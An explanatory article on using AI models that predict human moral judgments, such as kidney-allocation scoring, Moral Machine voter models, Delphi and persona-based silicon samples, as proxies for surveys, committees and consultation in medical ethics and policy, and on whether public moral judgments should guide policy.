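# Using AI models of human moral judgment as proxies in ethics review and policy design

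## What would an AI model of moral judgment stand in for?

A moral judgment model is an AI system that predicts how people would morally judge a case, such as an act, a policy or a plan for a medical study. Its predictions do not establish what is right. Some researchers want to use them in decisions that normally rest on committees, surveys or public consultation. The main examples are medical decisions: which patients a hospital treats first in a disaster, who receives a donated organ, and whether a study on human volunteers may go ahead.

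A hospital writing a triage policy for ventilators has to decide who gets one when there are too few for everyone. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* sets out competing principles for such policies. The hospital might try to save the most lives or the most years of life. It might give every patient an equal chance, by lottery or first come, first served, or it might favour the sickest or people whose work others depend on. The hospital can use medical knowledge to estimate how likely a patient is to survive on a ventilator, but not to decide which of these principles to follow.

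Professional bodies have not agreed on an answer either. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes guidance from the COVID-19 pandemic. The British Medical Association aimed for the greatest medical benefit to the greatest number, but it also listed being an essential worker as a consideration, even though that does not improve the patient's own chances. Where two patients would benefit equally, the Australian health department put vulnerable groups, people with dependants and frontline medical workers first. An expert panel that included the American College of Chest Physicians suggested prioritising children or pregnant women.

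So the hospital has reason to find out what local people think. It could survey them, as Chan and colleagues surveyed people across the UK. They asked 525 residents to name features of a patient that should or should not matter, then asked another 505 whether each of 30 features should count for a patient, against the patient, or neither. The hospital could also convene a panel. Public Health – Seattle & King County's *Public Engagement Project Final Report* (2019) describes four forums on rationing in a severe flu pandemic, where 153 people filled in surveys on their own, talked in small groups and then met in a full session. A third option is to ask a language model what local people would say.

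Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on large amounts of text. That text includes many arguments about right and wrong, which is why a model can guess how people would answer a moral question. For example, in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave language models stories about two patients who need the same treatment. They had each model answer as if it were a participant in a study, rating the patients' responsibility on a five-point scale and choosing who should be treated. Each conversation counted as one participant, and the researchers cleared the history before starting the next. They wanted to compare models with people, and they do not necessarily advocate letting models make such decisions.

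The hospital would use the same kind of output for a different purpose, as a proxy. A proxy is a prediction that someone uses in a decision for which they would otherwise seek the judgment of real people. Whether a prediction is a proxy depends more on its use than on the technology behind it, so a proxy need not come from a chatbot. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a much narrower system that learns from people's choices between pairs of kidney patients.

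### What people judge, what they would judge, and what is right

Suppose a resident tells the hospital that patients over seventty should go to the back of the queue. This is a raw judgment, one that a person makes at once, without added information or discussion. A model that predicts such judgments describes what people actually judge.

The resident may hold this view only because she believes that nobody over seventy survives on a ventilator, and she might drop it if told that some do. People's current judgments can therefore differ from the ones they would make under better conditions, which may be either considered or idealised. A considered judgment is what a person answers after receiving information and discussing the matter with others. An idealised judgment is what the person would answer if informed, clear-headed and impartial. Researchers can check a model's predictions of considered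 judgments by running a forum like the ones in Seattle and asking people again at the end. They can't check predictions of idealised judgments by observation, because nobody is ever fully informed and free of bias.

What the hospital ought to do is a further question, because residents could discuss a rule at length, with all the facts, and still agree on an unjust one. A model can correctly predict a prejudiced answer, so its accuracy doesn't show that the answer is right.

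People who propose these models mostly avoid claiming that they reveal what is moral. Chan and colleagues say only that public opinion is relevant to policy makers who want to respond to a community's values, and they do not draw moral conclusions directly from it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg go further with a proposal called Artificial Improved Democracy, which would correct the predictions for ignorance, confusion and bias, but they too deny that the result would show what is really moral. They need only the claim that disapproval by ideally informed and impartial observers is evidence that an act is wrong, which is weaker than some philosophers' view that such disapproval makes it wrong. They also allow that even ideal observers might sometimes be mistaken.

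Ordinary phrasing makes it easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. If a consultant reports that "the model finds the draft policy acceptable", the hospital's board could take this to mean that most residents would accept the policy today, that they would accept it after some thought, or that it is acceptable. The model predicted at most one of these. The same ambiguity affects the choice between a survey and a panel. A survey mostly collects raw judgments, while a panel produces considered ones, so a model fitted to quick survey answers is a candidate to replace the survey. It could replace the panel only if discussion would not have changed many minds, or if developers had also trained it to predict how discussion changes them.

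### What committees and consultations do

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve research on people before it starts. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *IRB membership* (2020), requires at least five members with varied backgrounds, including one with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly non-scientific concerns, and one with no tie to the institution. The rule also calls for the membership to be sensitive to "community attitudes", and a prediction of public judgment might seem useful for this.

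*IRB review of research* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the board approve a study, require changes to it or turn it down. The code's separate rules for research that the Food and Drug Administration oversees give boards the same powers. Approval takes a majority of the members present at a meeting, except on a faster track for low-risk studies. Among other things, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that the selection of participants is fair. It should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, for example on public policy. This complicates the use of a model, because members of the public may well dislike a study for what a government could do with its results. An accurate prediction of that dislike would bring into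 the discussion a consideration that the board should leave out.

Hospitals also have ethics committees that advise on patient care rather than approve research. Most of what philosophers have written about AI and bedside decisions concerns these committees.

Consultation means asking the people affected by a decision for their views before it is made, with a duty to consider the answers. This duty distinguishes consultation from an opinion poll, whose results a hospital may ignore. Everyday usage is looser. NHS England's *Guidance on working with people and communities* groups consultation with engagement, participation, involvement and co-production, and notes that the terms overlap and mean different things to different people.

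In 2014, the UK Supreme Court considered a case in which a London borough had consulted residents on a cut to council tax support as if no alternative existed. In the judgment, which Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* reproduces at length, Lord Wilson gave three reasons for requiring fair consultation. It tends to produce better decisions, because the decision-maker receives the relevant information and tests it. It spares people the sense of injustice they would feel if nobody had heard them. It also reflects the democratic principle that people should have a part in decisions about their own community. A good prediction of residents' views might help with the information. It is much harder to see how it could serve the other two purposes, because residents whose views a computer guessed correctly have still not had a say. Whether a simulation could ever satisfy a legal duty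 to consult is a separate question.

A model could try to predict the content of a survey answer, a committee vote or a reply to a consultation. But the vote also authorises something, and the reply places a duty on whoever asked for it. Even if a model predicted every vote of an ethics committee correctly, its predictions would not approve any studies.

### The attraction and the worries

Surveying people can cost little, so the usual case for a proxy, that it is cheap and fast, is weaker on cost than it sounds. Chan and colleagues paid each person in their first survey between £0.78 and £2.18. Payments to the 525 people in the final sample therefore came to less than £1,200, excluding fees and staff time, which a hospital could afford. Forums cost more because they need rooms, facilitators and hours of everyone's time.

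Speed is a better argument. Chan and colleagues recruited those participants over two weeks in June 2020, after the British Medical Association had published its guidance in April. Still, an emergency does not always rule out asking people. *Incorporating Stakeholder Perspectives on Scarce Resource Allocation* (Bruno and Hurwitz, 2021) describes how, during the first year of COVID-19, a bioethics department had to recommend whether healthcare workers and other essential staff should get priority for scarce treatment. The department involved patients and health professionals. Because of the crisis, it chose to increase community involvement, though it had to balance this against the need to act quickly.

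Some individual decisions are too urgent for a survey or committee to help. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a kidney surgeon who was woken by a phone call at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive the kidney, with no time to read the charts. There are also too many possible cases to ask the public about each one. Ten yes-or-no features can describe 1,024 different patients, or more than half a million pairs, and the 30 features in Chan and colleagues' second survey would describe over a billion patients. Some model has to fill the gaps, even if it is only a simple formula fitted to survey answers.

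Defenders of proxies also point out that human committees have faults. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that members of hospital ethics committees rarely have time to review all the information carefully, and that some members get more attention than others whose views are equally valid. Experts' values can also differ from those of the community, whose taxes pay for public hospitals. Because of these faults, a model should be compared with a committee as it really works. But they are at least as good a reason to improve committees as to replace them.

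Using a model this way raises several worries, however. It may match people on familiar scenarios but go wrong when the wording changes slightly, which is the main concern of *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). It may underrepresent the variety in human opinion and exaggerate the majority view, a problem that Hosseini and colleagues note in earlier research. It may be least accurate about the people whom a decision affects most, if they wrote little of the text it learned from. It may predict that people will object without revealing why, so the hospital would not know what to fix. Public opinion may be a poor guide even when the model predicts it perfectly, a dispute that became prominent with the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. People may resent a decision they were not consulted about. Doctors or officials who rely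 on such a system may get out of practice at making moral judgments themselves, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think this danger is overstated.

### Four roles, in rising order of authority

How much these worries matter depends on what the prediction is allowed to do. At the hospital, a model could take any of four roles:

1. Pre-testing: staff try out survey questions and draft rules on the model before showing them to people.
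2. Flagging: the model lists objections that residents are likely to raise, and staff look into them.
3. Advising: the people who decide see the model's prediction next to evidence from real residents.
4. Replacing: the prediction takes the place of the survey, panel or consultation, and nobody asks the residents.

In pre-testing, a bad prediction does little harm, because if the model wrongly suggests that a question is clear, the first real respondents will show that it is not. Flagging objections carries a risk that is harder to notice. A false alarm wastes a few hours, but if the model misses an objection, staff may believe they have covered everything and not look for the residents who would have raised it.

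A model used as an adviser can change the outcome, so its accuracy matters a good deal. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose such an adviser for the surgeon at 3 a.m. It would learn from her own choices in hundreds of test cases and predict what she would decide if she were not tired, rushed or biased. She would still make the decision herself, but she could be more confident if the prediction matched her judgment. If it differed, she would have a reason to stop and think, and perhaps to call a colleague.

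Replacing the survey with a model removes the human answers that the other roles keep as a check on the model's predictions. The hospital would then have no way to discover that the model had misjudged its residents until they complained or someone ran the survey.

A model that officially advises can in practice replace the people whose judgment it predicts. If the hospital's only human evidence is a five-year-old survey on a different disease, the model is effectively the only source for the residents' views. Budgets make this more likely, because once a prediction is available, a new survey looks like an expense that someone has to justify. The model's role also depends on whose judgment it predicts. A model of the surgeon's own values advises her, since she is there to disagree with it. But if she consults a model of what the community would want at 3 a.m., with no other record of the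 community's views, the model has replaced the community for that decision, even though she still makes the choice.

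## How are these models built?

Some moral judgment models learn from choices that people make in a single domain, such as kidney transplants. Their builders pick a few features of the patients and fit a formula to the choices. Other models are language models that take a description of a case and produce an answer that a person might give. They accept almost any case, whereas a formula covers only the cases that its features can describe. However, anyone can read the formula, and it is much harder to find out why a language model gives the answer it does.

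### Scoring kidney patients from paired choices

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who would donate one but is not a medical match. A kidney exchange collects these patient-donor pairs and looks for swaps in which each donor gives to another pair's patient. Nobody can find the best set of swaps in a large pool by hand, so exchanges use software, often with weights that a committee has assigned to the possible transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to base these weights on ordinary people's moral judgments instead in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

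The researchers ran their surveys between autumn 2016 and summer 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. To choose which features to use, they asked 100 people to name four that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. People named age 80 times as a feature that ought to count and 10 times as one that ought not, though the researchers admit that age probably did better because the instructions mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, got 53 mentions for and 5 against, general health got 44 and 9, and having dependents got 18 and 5. The researchers kept only the top three.

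Next they gave each feature two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people went through all 28 pairs, choosing each time who should get the only available kidney.

The researchers turned these 8,092 choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that treats each choice as a contest between two players. Every profile has a score, w, and the scores predict how often people will choose one profile over another:

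P(A chosen over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

If A has a score of 1 and B has 0.25, the probability of choosing A is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, so the model predicts that about eight people in ten would give the kidney to A. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 4 and 1 would give the same prediction. A computer looks for the set of scores that best fits all the choices together, and these scores usually don't fit any single pair exactly.

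Freedman and colleagues set the top score at 1. The last column below applies the formula to their published scores.

| Patient | Score | Predicted chance of being chosen over the top patient |
|---|---|---|
| 30, drinks rarely, no other illness | 1 | – |
| 30, drinks rarely, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 19% |
| 30, drinks heavily, no other illness | 0.103 | 9% |
| 70, drinks rarely, no other illness | 0.070 | 7% |
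| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 3% |
| 70, drinks rarely, cancer in remission | 0.024 | 2% |
| 70, drinks heavily, no other illness | 0.011 | 1% |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.3% |

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that the scores cannot be read as the value society places on each patient. If people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten, that does not show that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much, because nearly everyone might favour the young patient by a small margin.

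Freedman and colleagues accept that the size of the gaps between scores may not mean much, and their design limits its effect. The software first ignores the scores and finds the largest number of patients it can match. It then picks the matching of that size with the highest total score. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor of type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both. If the two competing patients differ only in age, the 30-year-old gets the kidney. Three transplants always beat two, whoever the patients are, because the survey didn't cover trade-offs between the number of patients and their profiles.

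The researchers tried this in 20 simulations, each covering five years. The software matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores, but with them it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal weights in the same order, so the objection about value makes little difference to this use.

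Breaking ties mattered a lot to some patients. Most of the effect fell on pairs that are hard to match, such as those where the patient has blood type O. Freedman and colleagues present all this as a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and other staff to help set the weights.

### The seven steps of Artificial Improved Democracy

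Sinnott-Armstrong was part of the kidney team, and his proposal with Skorburg, Artificial Improved Democracy (AID), extends its method to other moral problems. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list seven steps:

1. Ask the public or experts to describe moral problems in the area.
2. Ask them which features of those problems are morally relevant.
3. Edit the features to make them clear, remove repeats and fill gaps.
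4. Write cases in which the features conflict.
5. Ask people which act is wrong in each case.
6. Work out a model of each person's judgments.
7. Apply the models to new cases and improve them.

Only then would builders correct the models towards idealised judgments.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think that people are better at naming relevant features than at giving them weights. They therefore infer the weights from people's choices between patients, although asking for the weights directly could take less effort. *AI Methods in Bioethics* (Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, 2020) gives an example in which one patient is 34, has two dependents and used to have three drinks a day, while the other is 46, has one dependent and never drank. After enough choices like this, a computer can estimate how a person trades one feature against another. Fixed weights may still be too simple,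 since many people would count five children in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if the patient had a conviction for child abuse.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also consider building a model without a list of features. For example, a thousand people might each describe a hundred moral problems in their own words and judge problems that others had written. A deep-learning system would then look for any pattern in the wording that predicted the verdicts. The builders would not have to decide which features are relevant. But the system would need an enormous amount of data, since any word might matter, and it would predict whether people condemn an act but not show why they do.

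Some researchers prefer features that people recognise as reasons, because patients who lose out on a kidney often deserve an explanation. A patient can dispute the claim that seventy is too old far more easily than a pattern of word frequencies. Still, a readable formula does not always contain the real reason. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that people who choose younger patients may care about life expectancy and use age as a rough guide to it. To find out, researchers would have to vary age and life expectancy separately.

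### Letting models of voters vote

Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's choices into one set of scores. Noothigattu and colleagues instead modeled each person separately and then combined the models. They used data from the Moral Machine, the driverless-car experiment, in which about 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices.

The researchers describe each possible outcome by 22 features, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. They add the total number of victims as an extra feature. For each voter, a computer estimates a weight for every feature. The model multiplies each feature of an outcome by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the voter will probably prefer the outcome with the higher sum.

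In principle, the 1.3 million models could then vote on each new case. There is no time for this when a car is about to crash, so the researchers average all the models' weights in advance and use the result as a single model. They prove that, given this model, the top-scoring outcome would be a winner under a wide range of common voting rules. This removes one dispute about how to count votes, but averaging the weights is itself a decision about how to combine people's judgments.

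Their test compared the averaged model with a simulated vote among the individual models. The two picked the same outcome 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the outcome, but the test didn't show whether either method matches how the real voters would have judged those cases.

Each voter's model is based on only about 14 choices. In a simpler test with invented voters and ten features, the models led to the right winner 84% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across a million people. They also cite a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff served as the voters. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models of their preferences predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

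### Predicting answers from text

Delphi takes a plain description of a case, whereas the models described so far need someone to translate the case into features. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday acts, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. They took the judgments from existing datasets, rewrote them as questions and answers, and adjusted a language model until its answers resembled the crowdworkers'. A user types in an act and gets a short verdict. For example, the verdict on killing a bear is that it is wrong. The verdict changes to "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, but not for killing a bear to please a child.

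Some of these verdicts are not really moral. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of an earlier version of Delphi, notes that the model labeled drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy. A hospital using such a model to look for moral objections could get medical advice mixed in.

Delphi gives no reasons, and Jiang and colleagues themselves call the underlying model opaque. They also built a hybrid system that splits a description into parts, such as shooting a bear and saving a child. The system collects a judgment on each part, adds general rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that causes the fewest contradictions. A user can follow these steps, but many of the judgments they use still come from Delphi.

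Unlike Delphi, which predicts one answer for everyone, persona prompting aims to predict how answers differ between groups, and it needs no extra training. The method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues turned the details of real US survey participants into short first-person texts, for example about being a young, white, conservative man and a strong Republican. Each text stopped where the survey answer belonged, and OpenAI's GPT-3 continued it. The researchers used thousands of these texts to produce what they call a silicon sample, a set of synthetic respondents that mirrors the survey's participants.

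Drawing the personas from a representative survey corrects for the fact that some groups write more of the internet than others, but not for errors in what the model predicts about each group. Suppose a town is half old and half young, and the model predicts that 40% of the old and 70% of the young support a triage rule. The forecast for the town is 55%. If only 20% of older residents support the rule, the forecast is wrong even though the mix of ages is right.

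Researchers have since moved to newer models, such as GPT 5.4 in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026). The output can be a choice, a rating or free text. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that asks for a free-text reply and converts it into a rating by measuring its similarity to a set of reference statements. A user can read the persona and ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the answer. Changing one trait in the persona and running the question again is a better check, though it only shows what affects the model, which may not be what affects people.

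A persona made of an age, a party and a few other traits fits many people who disagree with one another, whereas a digital twin starts from much richer data about one person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys. To predict a person's answer to a question, the researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study) that person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and told it to imitate them. They left the answer they wanted to predict out of the prompt, and excluded questions that overlapped too closely with the material in it.

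The twins predicted survey answers better than simple personas did, but a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did better still. That model would help a hospital looking for a proxy only a little, because the hospital would first need to survey some people about its triage rule. The reasons for a twin's answer would also be unclear to staff, who could read in a transcript that a man had nursed his dying father but could not tell whether this had shaped his twin's answer about ventilators.

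To build Centaur, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They used this text to train Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. The training counted only errors in predicting what participants did, so the model did not learn to reproduce the instructions. A user gives Centaur the text of an experiment and the choices a participant has made so far, and it returns a probability for each possible next choice.

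The experiments covered topics such as memory, learning and gambling-like games. Binz and colleagues left an experiment on moral decisions out of the training data to test whether Centaur could handle a new kind of task, and they report that it could. Its moral predictions therefore presumably draw on the text Llama had already learned from and on general patterns in how people behave in experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that evaluating such a model requires a close look at its training data. Centaur also gives probabilities without reasons, and a good prediction does not show that it reached the answer as a person would.

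These methods can be combined. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) suggests building twins on top of models like Centaur by adding data that follows the same individuals across several studies.

### What builders decide for the public

Freedman and colleagues left dependents out of the kidney model because few participants had thought of them unprompted, so the model gives no weight to a patient's small children, however strongly the public feels about them. They concede that people might endorse other features, such as a criminal record, if asked directly. The Moral Machine, by contrast, included gender and profession, which Noothigattu and colleagues admit is contentious. Skorburg and colleagues would remove race or religion from a model if people say that these should not count but their choices suggest otherwise. There is a good case for this, but the model then no longer predicts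 what people choose.

Builders also decide whose answers to collect, and a larger sample does not settle which groups should count. Freedman and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers may not resemble the general population. Even with a representative sample available, a hospital might prefer to hear from kidney patients. The Pittsburgh charity asked only people involved in its work.

The form of the question can rule out a whole moral position. Participants in the kidney survey had to pick one of two patients, so those who favored a lottery couldn't say so, and their forced choices were scored as preferences. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg later added the option of flipping a coin. With language models, the wording of the prompt and the technical settings also matter. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeated one of Argyle and colleagues' studies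 with different models, settings, prompt formats and personal details. The original study had compared how closely people's traits and answers were related in human and simulated data. Depending on the set-up, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Builders need human answers to see which set-up works best, so a hospital that uses a proxy because it lacks those answers can't tell.

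Finally, someone has to choose a rule for combining the judgments of people who disagree. Suppose 60% of residents would always favour the younger patient and 40% the one who has waited longer. If the residents' models vote on each case separately, the majority wins every time. Averaging the models' weights could give a different result, since people with stronger preferences would pull the average further. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests rules meant to give minorities a fair share of influence over a series of decisions, using Moral Machine data with a model of each country as a voter. At the hospital, such a rule might let waiting time settle about four in ten of the disputed cases, but two patients in the same position could then receive different answers depending on when they arrived.

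## Should public moral judgments guide policy at all?

Even a model that predicted public judgments perfectly would be of little use to a policymaker if those judgments should not affect the policy. The Moral Machine is a good test case because it collected public judgments on a huge scale, and some of them contradict official rules for the same dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues used part of its data for their voter models, and other researchers have since given its dilemmas to language models, but the original experiment measured people's judgments.

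### What the Moral Machine found

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, describe a website that they launched in June 2016 and later translated into nine more languages. Each scenario on the site involves a driverless car whose brakes have failed. One group will die if the car stays on course, and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. In all, 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions.

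Each group has one to five members. One of the 13 scenarios in a session is completely random, and the other 12 include two for each of six contrasts: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or large people, and high or low social status. In every scenario, the software also randomly varies which group the car must swerve to spare, whether a group is in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

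The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several features of paired options to measure how much each feature affects people's choices. The result for each feature is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance that people choose an option when that feature changes. In the Moral Machine, choosing a group means sparing it.

Suppose people judge 200 scenarios that each set a younger group against an older one. In 100 of them, the car will spare the younger group if it stays on course, and people choose this 80 times. In the other 100, the car has to swerve to spare the younger group, and people choose this 69 times. Averaged over both situations, they spare the younger group 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%. The AMCE of being young is the difference:

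0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49

These counts are invented, but 0.49 is the figure Awad and colleagues report for age, and it means that people spared the younger group about three times in four. The figure depends on the design, since the site's age scenarios always set younger people against older ones. Awad and colleagues expect the effect would halve if they gave equal weight to scenarios with similar groups on both sides, where age can't sway anyone.

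The AMCE doesn't measure how many people hold a view. An effect of 0.49 could arise if everyone favoured the young to the same degree, or if 49% of people always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age. In the second case, most people would think that age should not count.

People's average preferences, from strongest to weakest, were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, legal over illegal crossers, executives over homeless people, the fit over the large, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. The first three stand out, and Awad and colleagues suggest them as building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics. The preference for staying on course has an AMCE of only 0.06, which means people kept the car on course about 53% of the time.

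The strength of these preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 participants and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, where people also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. A carmaker or government that wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose which population's views to use.

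### Germany's rules for the same dilemmas

In 2016, Germany's transport ministry, the BMVI, appointed an ethics commission on driverless cars. A former constitutional court judge chaired it, and its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car company managers, a bishop and the head of a consumer federation. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out the commission's 20 rules. In August 2017 the government adopted a plan to implement them, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

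Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, as most Moral Machine users did. Under Rule 9, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which allows for the public's preference for saving more lives. But the same rule strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, the third strongest in the experiment.

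In the Technical University of Munich's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, appealed to human dignity when asked about a car that must hit either a child or an older person. The commission's report also cites a 2006 Federal Constitutional Court judgment on a law about shooting down hijacked planes. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat the people sacrificed as mere instruments.

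The commission distinguished this from a general program that keeps the number of victims low. If such a program reduces everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who the victims will be. The commission compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. A program that spared the young would fail this test because it would reduce the risk for some people by raising it for others. The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them.

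### The case for counting public judgments

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that widely shared moral intuitions are evidence about what is right. Ethical theories conflict over dilemmas like these, so officials who relied on theory alone would have to pick one, and might pick the one that suited their existing views. Philosophers also test theories against their own intuitions about particular cases, though they are a small group with unusual backgrounds and the wording of a case can sway them too. If their intuitions count, it is hard to see why the public's should not. Savulescu and colleagues add that an intuition gains support when people in many cultures share it, provided that nobody has traced it to a bias. This condition matters because people in nearly every country also preferred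 to spare women over men.

Another argument for letting public moral judgments guide policy is that the public pays for many policies and lives with the results. Driverless cars, for example, pose risks to pedestrians who never chose to buy one. Savulescu and colleagues hold that, in a democracy, a policy's fit with public preferences is one reason to adopt it, though other reasons can outweigh it. An unpopular law can still be legitimate if the public helped make it, for example by electing the legislators who passed it.

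Policies that stray far from public opinion may also lose people's cooperation. Awad and colleagues point out that even rules that every ethicist agreed with would be useless if people disliked them so much that they refused to use driverless cars. They don't conclude that governments must give priority to children, but they warn that a government that decides not to will have to explain why, and will face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

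Public moral judgments can matter to policy even when they are wrong. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) cites low public support for organ donation as an example of a mistaken view. A health service that agrees might still have to plan around that view, because the service relies on people's willingness to donate.

However, people don't always cooperate with the rules they approve of. Savulescu and colleagues describe earlier research by members of the Moral Machine team, in which 76% of participants said that cars should save the most lives. Participants rated their likelihood of buying a car at 50 out of 100 if it protected its passengers, but at 19 if it would sacrifice them. They were also less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required it to save the most lives. A model of moral judgments would have predicted that people approve of this rule, but a government worried about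 cooperation would also need to know that they might not buy the cars.

### The case against

A widely shared belief can be wrong. Savulescu and colleagues give the examples of believing that women should be subordinate and that white people are superior, which were once almost universal views in some societies. People often made moral progress by arguing against common intuitions. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom they quote, would prefer to ignore our intuitions about particular cases, since many of them probably come from abandoned religions and outdated customs. The philosopher John Harris calls the Moral Machine experiment "useless" and thinks it outrageous that preferences gathered this way might decide who dies.

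Even if public judgments count as evidence in general, a majority may be prejudiced against the people a policy affects. The Moral Machine's dilemmas did not include choices between ethnic groups or religions, but Savulescu and colleagues note that in smaller studies of similar dilemmas, many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. In the Moral Machine's own results, users from countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may influence people's moral preferences, or that a society's norms may shape both its inequality and those preferences. Either way, a policy based on this preference would add to the disadvantages that homeless people already have.

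The users were also volunteers who came across the website. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. To test whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers of US users to match census data on age, gender, income and education. Most of the results barely changed, and the strongest preferences kept their order. But reweighting works only if, for example, older women who used the website have the same views as older women who didn't. The team accepts that policymakers should not treat the data as decisive. Awad told Inside Science that experts need not cater to public preferences, especially ones they find problematic.

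Finally, the scenarios are unlike most real decisions. Everyone on the road is clearly a child, an executive or a pensioner, and the users know for certain who will die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic, but needed them to keep the experiment manageable. In a real emergency, the car might mistake a short adult for a child, or swerve and save nobody. Doctors rationing ventilators also don't know for certain who will survive. People who firmly prefer one certain outcome to another may have no firm view about how to weigh a small chance of saving a child against a larger chance of saving an adult.

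### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine also gave users no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this affected answers in a study of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose which of two groups a car should save, while the others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

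In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues object that the third option was more attractive because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for most features, but for half of the questions its share was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

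Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that users could move after a session to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Answers from 585,531 users confirmed the strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. But the preference for high social status disappeared, and equal treatment was also the most common answer for gender and fitness. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, although the results were similar among users who had moved the relevant slider.

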